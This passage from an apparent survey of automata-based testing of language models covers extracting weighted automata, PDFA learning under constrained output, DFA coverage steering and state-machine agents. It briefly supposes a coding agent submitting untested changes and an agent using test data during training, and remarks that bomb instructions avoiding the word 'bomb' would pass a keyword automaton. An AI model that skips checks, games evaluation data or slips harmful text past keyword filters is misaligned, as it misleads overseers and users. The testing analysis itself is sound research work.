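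The matrix becomes far too large for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion prefixes of up to two tokens and as many suffixes, so the matrix has about 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that its size has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

They also propose a test of whether a black-box model is close to a known weighted automaton. The test samples strings from the model and adds up the differences between the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to each string. It should accept if the sum is below a threshold ε and reject if it is above. No finite sample can guarantee this, because a sum just below ε looks almost the same as one just above it.

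The proof relies on an existing test for short strings, which is only certain to accept when the distance between the two models is below ε/3 and to reject when it is above ε. If the models differ by 0.9ε on short strings and agree on all others, the program should accept, but the existing test may give either answer. A valid guarantee would need a gap between the distances that count as close and those that count as far.

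A tester could use such a comparison to find errors in the model only if the known automaton is a specification that does not come from the model.

HMMs offer a more practical way to calculate with a weighted automaton. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which researchers trained an HMM to imitate a language model, then calculated the probability that a text up to a certain length satisfies a given DFA. This is feasible because a program only has to track pairs of one HMM state and one DFA state. With 100 HMM states and the four-state DFA of the running example, there are 400 pairs, no matter how many strings there are. The researchers used the result to steer the language model towards text that the DFA accepts. A tester could use the same calculation to estimate how often forbidden text appears, but the estimate would be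 for the HMM, so its accuracy for the language model would depend on how closely the HMM imitates it.

### Learning under a restricted output

Extraction takes far fewer queries if the language model may use only a few symbols. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-2 with a guiding automaton that determines which symbols the model can produce at each point. They set the probability of every other symbol to zero and rescaled the probabilities of the allowed symbols to add up to 1. The learning algorithm then extracts a PDFA from the combination, using only the guide's alphabet.

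The algorithm compares rounded probabilities and skips transitions with zero probability. On randomly generated automata with about 1,000 states, skipping these transitions made it about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

In the first experiment, the guide allowed sentences that began with "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and ended with one of ten fields. The program kept only the two most likely fields in each case. It ran twice, with different tokenizer settings.

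| Sentence | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

With the space, "medicine" is a single token. Without it, the tokenizer splits the word into "med", "ic" and "ine", and the program multiplies their probabilities. A tester measuring gender bias would get quite different results from the same model. In the first column, engineering appears only for the man, and in the second only for the woman. GPT-2 still assigns the missing fields some probability, but the program removed everything outside the top two. The extracted automaton therefore describes the model together with the guide, the tokenizer and the sampling rule.

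The second experiment tested fidelity. Carrasco and colleagues sampled 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2 and from the extracted PDFA. When the guide allowed only the digits 0 to 9, none of their statistical tests found a difference between the two sets of numbers or their lengths (p-values from 0.49 to 0.99). These results are consistent with a very accurate automaton, but they cannot prove that the distributions are the same.

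When the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the PDFA still matched on a coarse test with ten intervals, which mainly checks the first digit. With 20 intervals, and on the tests of exact values and lengths, the difference was highly significant. Each state now had up to 994 transitions instead of 10, but the time allowed for learning them rose only from 30 seconds to 300. The larger alphabet may therefore have been enough to cause the mismatch, though it is still far smaller than a full vocabulary.

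The learned PDFA can serve as a coverage universe for a model that always runs under the same restrictions. Its states differ in the probabilities of what comes next, so they are less arbitrary than grid cells, although the rounding still affects how many states there are. Like any extracted automaton, it is not an independent oracle.

### Automata taken from the task

Language model output that a program has to process often has a fixed format, and developers can write an automaton for that format without extracting one from the model. Structured generation tools already convert a regular expression into a DFA, track the DFA's state as the text grows, and block every token that would make a valid output impossible.

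Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, measured how much of such a DFA a model's output covers. They generated 1,000 texts in each of four formats with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard method left most of the DFA uncovered. The email addresses visited 8 of 43 states, and none had a name in quotation marks, as in `"user"@example.com`, although the format allows it. Increasing the randomness of the sampling raised this to only 10 states.

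Their own method counts how often earlier texts moved from each state to each other state, and raises the scores of tokens that lead to rarely used transitions. It reduces this bonus for states that the current text has already visited, to keep the model from looping.

| Format | States in the DFA | State coverage, standard | State coverage, steered | Transition coverage, standard | Transition coverage, steered |
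|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 43 | 18.6% | 95.3% | 20.5% | 31.6% |
| CSS colour codes | 1,309 | 17.0% | 62.5% | 7.6% | 24.9% |
| JSON objects with three fields | 216 | 31.9% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Any text without the word "bomb" | 12 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 12.1% | 28.7% |

Complete state coverage is impossible here because each of these DFAs has a dead state that only invalid text can reach. For email addresses, the steered texts missed only two states. One is the dead state, and the other is probably the start state, which the formula counts only if a text returns to it. But these texts used less than a third of the transitions, so a tester who looked only at states would wrongly think the texts had tested almost all of the format.

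Luan and colleagues then used the generated texts to test two Python libraries, one for checking email addresses and one for converting colours. Branch coverage rose from 46.2% to 59.1% for the email library and from 78.0% to 83.2% for the colour library. This is independent evidence that covering the format's automaton helps produce varied tests, because the libraries are unrelated to the language model. The experiment does not show that the additional tests found any faults.

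A format automaton can also serve as an oracle, and it is independent of the model because people wrote it. When a model generates text freely, each violation of the format is a real error. But if the tool already blocks invalid tokens, every completed text passes, so the check provides no information about the model. The automaton also checks only the form of the text. A valid email address for the wrong person passes, and instructions for making a bomb could pass if they don't contain the word "bomb".

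In some tasks, a known automaton describes more than the format. In a simple game, for example, the states can be the squares and the transitions can be the moves. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer's output is consistent with the state equivalences of a known automaton. In the running example, such a test could check that the model allows the same continuations after the equivalent prefixes 10 and 0110, and that it allows 00 after 1 but not after 10.

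Checking single symbols would not be enough. A model that always writes a 1 never breaks the rule about zeros, but it treats all states alike. Comparing continuations after 1 and 10 exposes this, since the model does not allow 00 after either. The known automaton supplies both the pairs of states to cover and the correct answer for each pair, so the test has a coverage universe and an oracle independent of the model. The test works only for tasks with a known automaton, and long distinguishing continuations may be hard to find if there are many states.

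### State machines for agents

A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and receives the results as further input. Treating each action as one symbol reduces the alphabet from 100,000 tokens to perhaps ten actions. With 100 prefixes and 50 suffixes, an L* table then has up to 55,000 entries. However, each query may require a whole run of the agent. At one minute per run, the table would take 38 days to fill, even without repeating runs to account for sampling.

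Learning from recorded runs avoids these queries. The AAlergia algorithm, which Dong and colleagues used on sequences of clusters, could also build a probabilistic automaton from sequences of actions. Suppose a coding agent ran the tests before submitting its changes in 80 of 100 recorded runs, and submitted them straight after editing in the other 20. The automaton would contain both paths. A tester could use it to see which paths a test suite has not exercised, but the automaton would not show that submitting untested changes is a mistake. It would also lack any action that never occurred in the recorded runs, including the rare and dangerous ones a tester may care about most.

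Developers can instead design the state machine first and let the language model act only within it. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) defines agents as Kripke structures, which are state machines that list the facts true in each state. Whenever several transitions are possible, the language model chooses one. Developers can add constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. For example, a constraint can forbid an agent that learns grammars from using its test data during training. The program rejects any choice that would break a constraint.

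Such a design gives the tester a coverage universe before the agent first runs, and the constraints serve as a partial oracle written by people. But because the program enforces them, a test should find a violation only if the enforcement is faulty. The remaining errors are in what the constraints leave open, such as whether the grammar the agent learns is correct.
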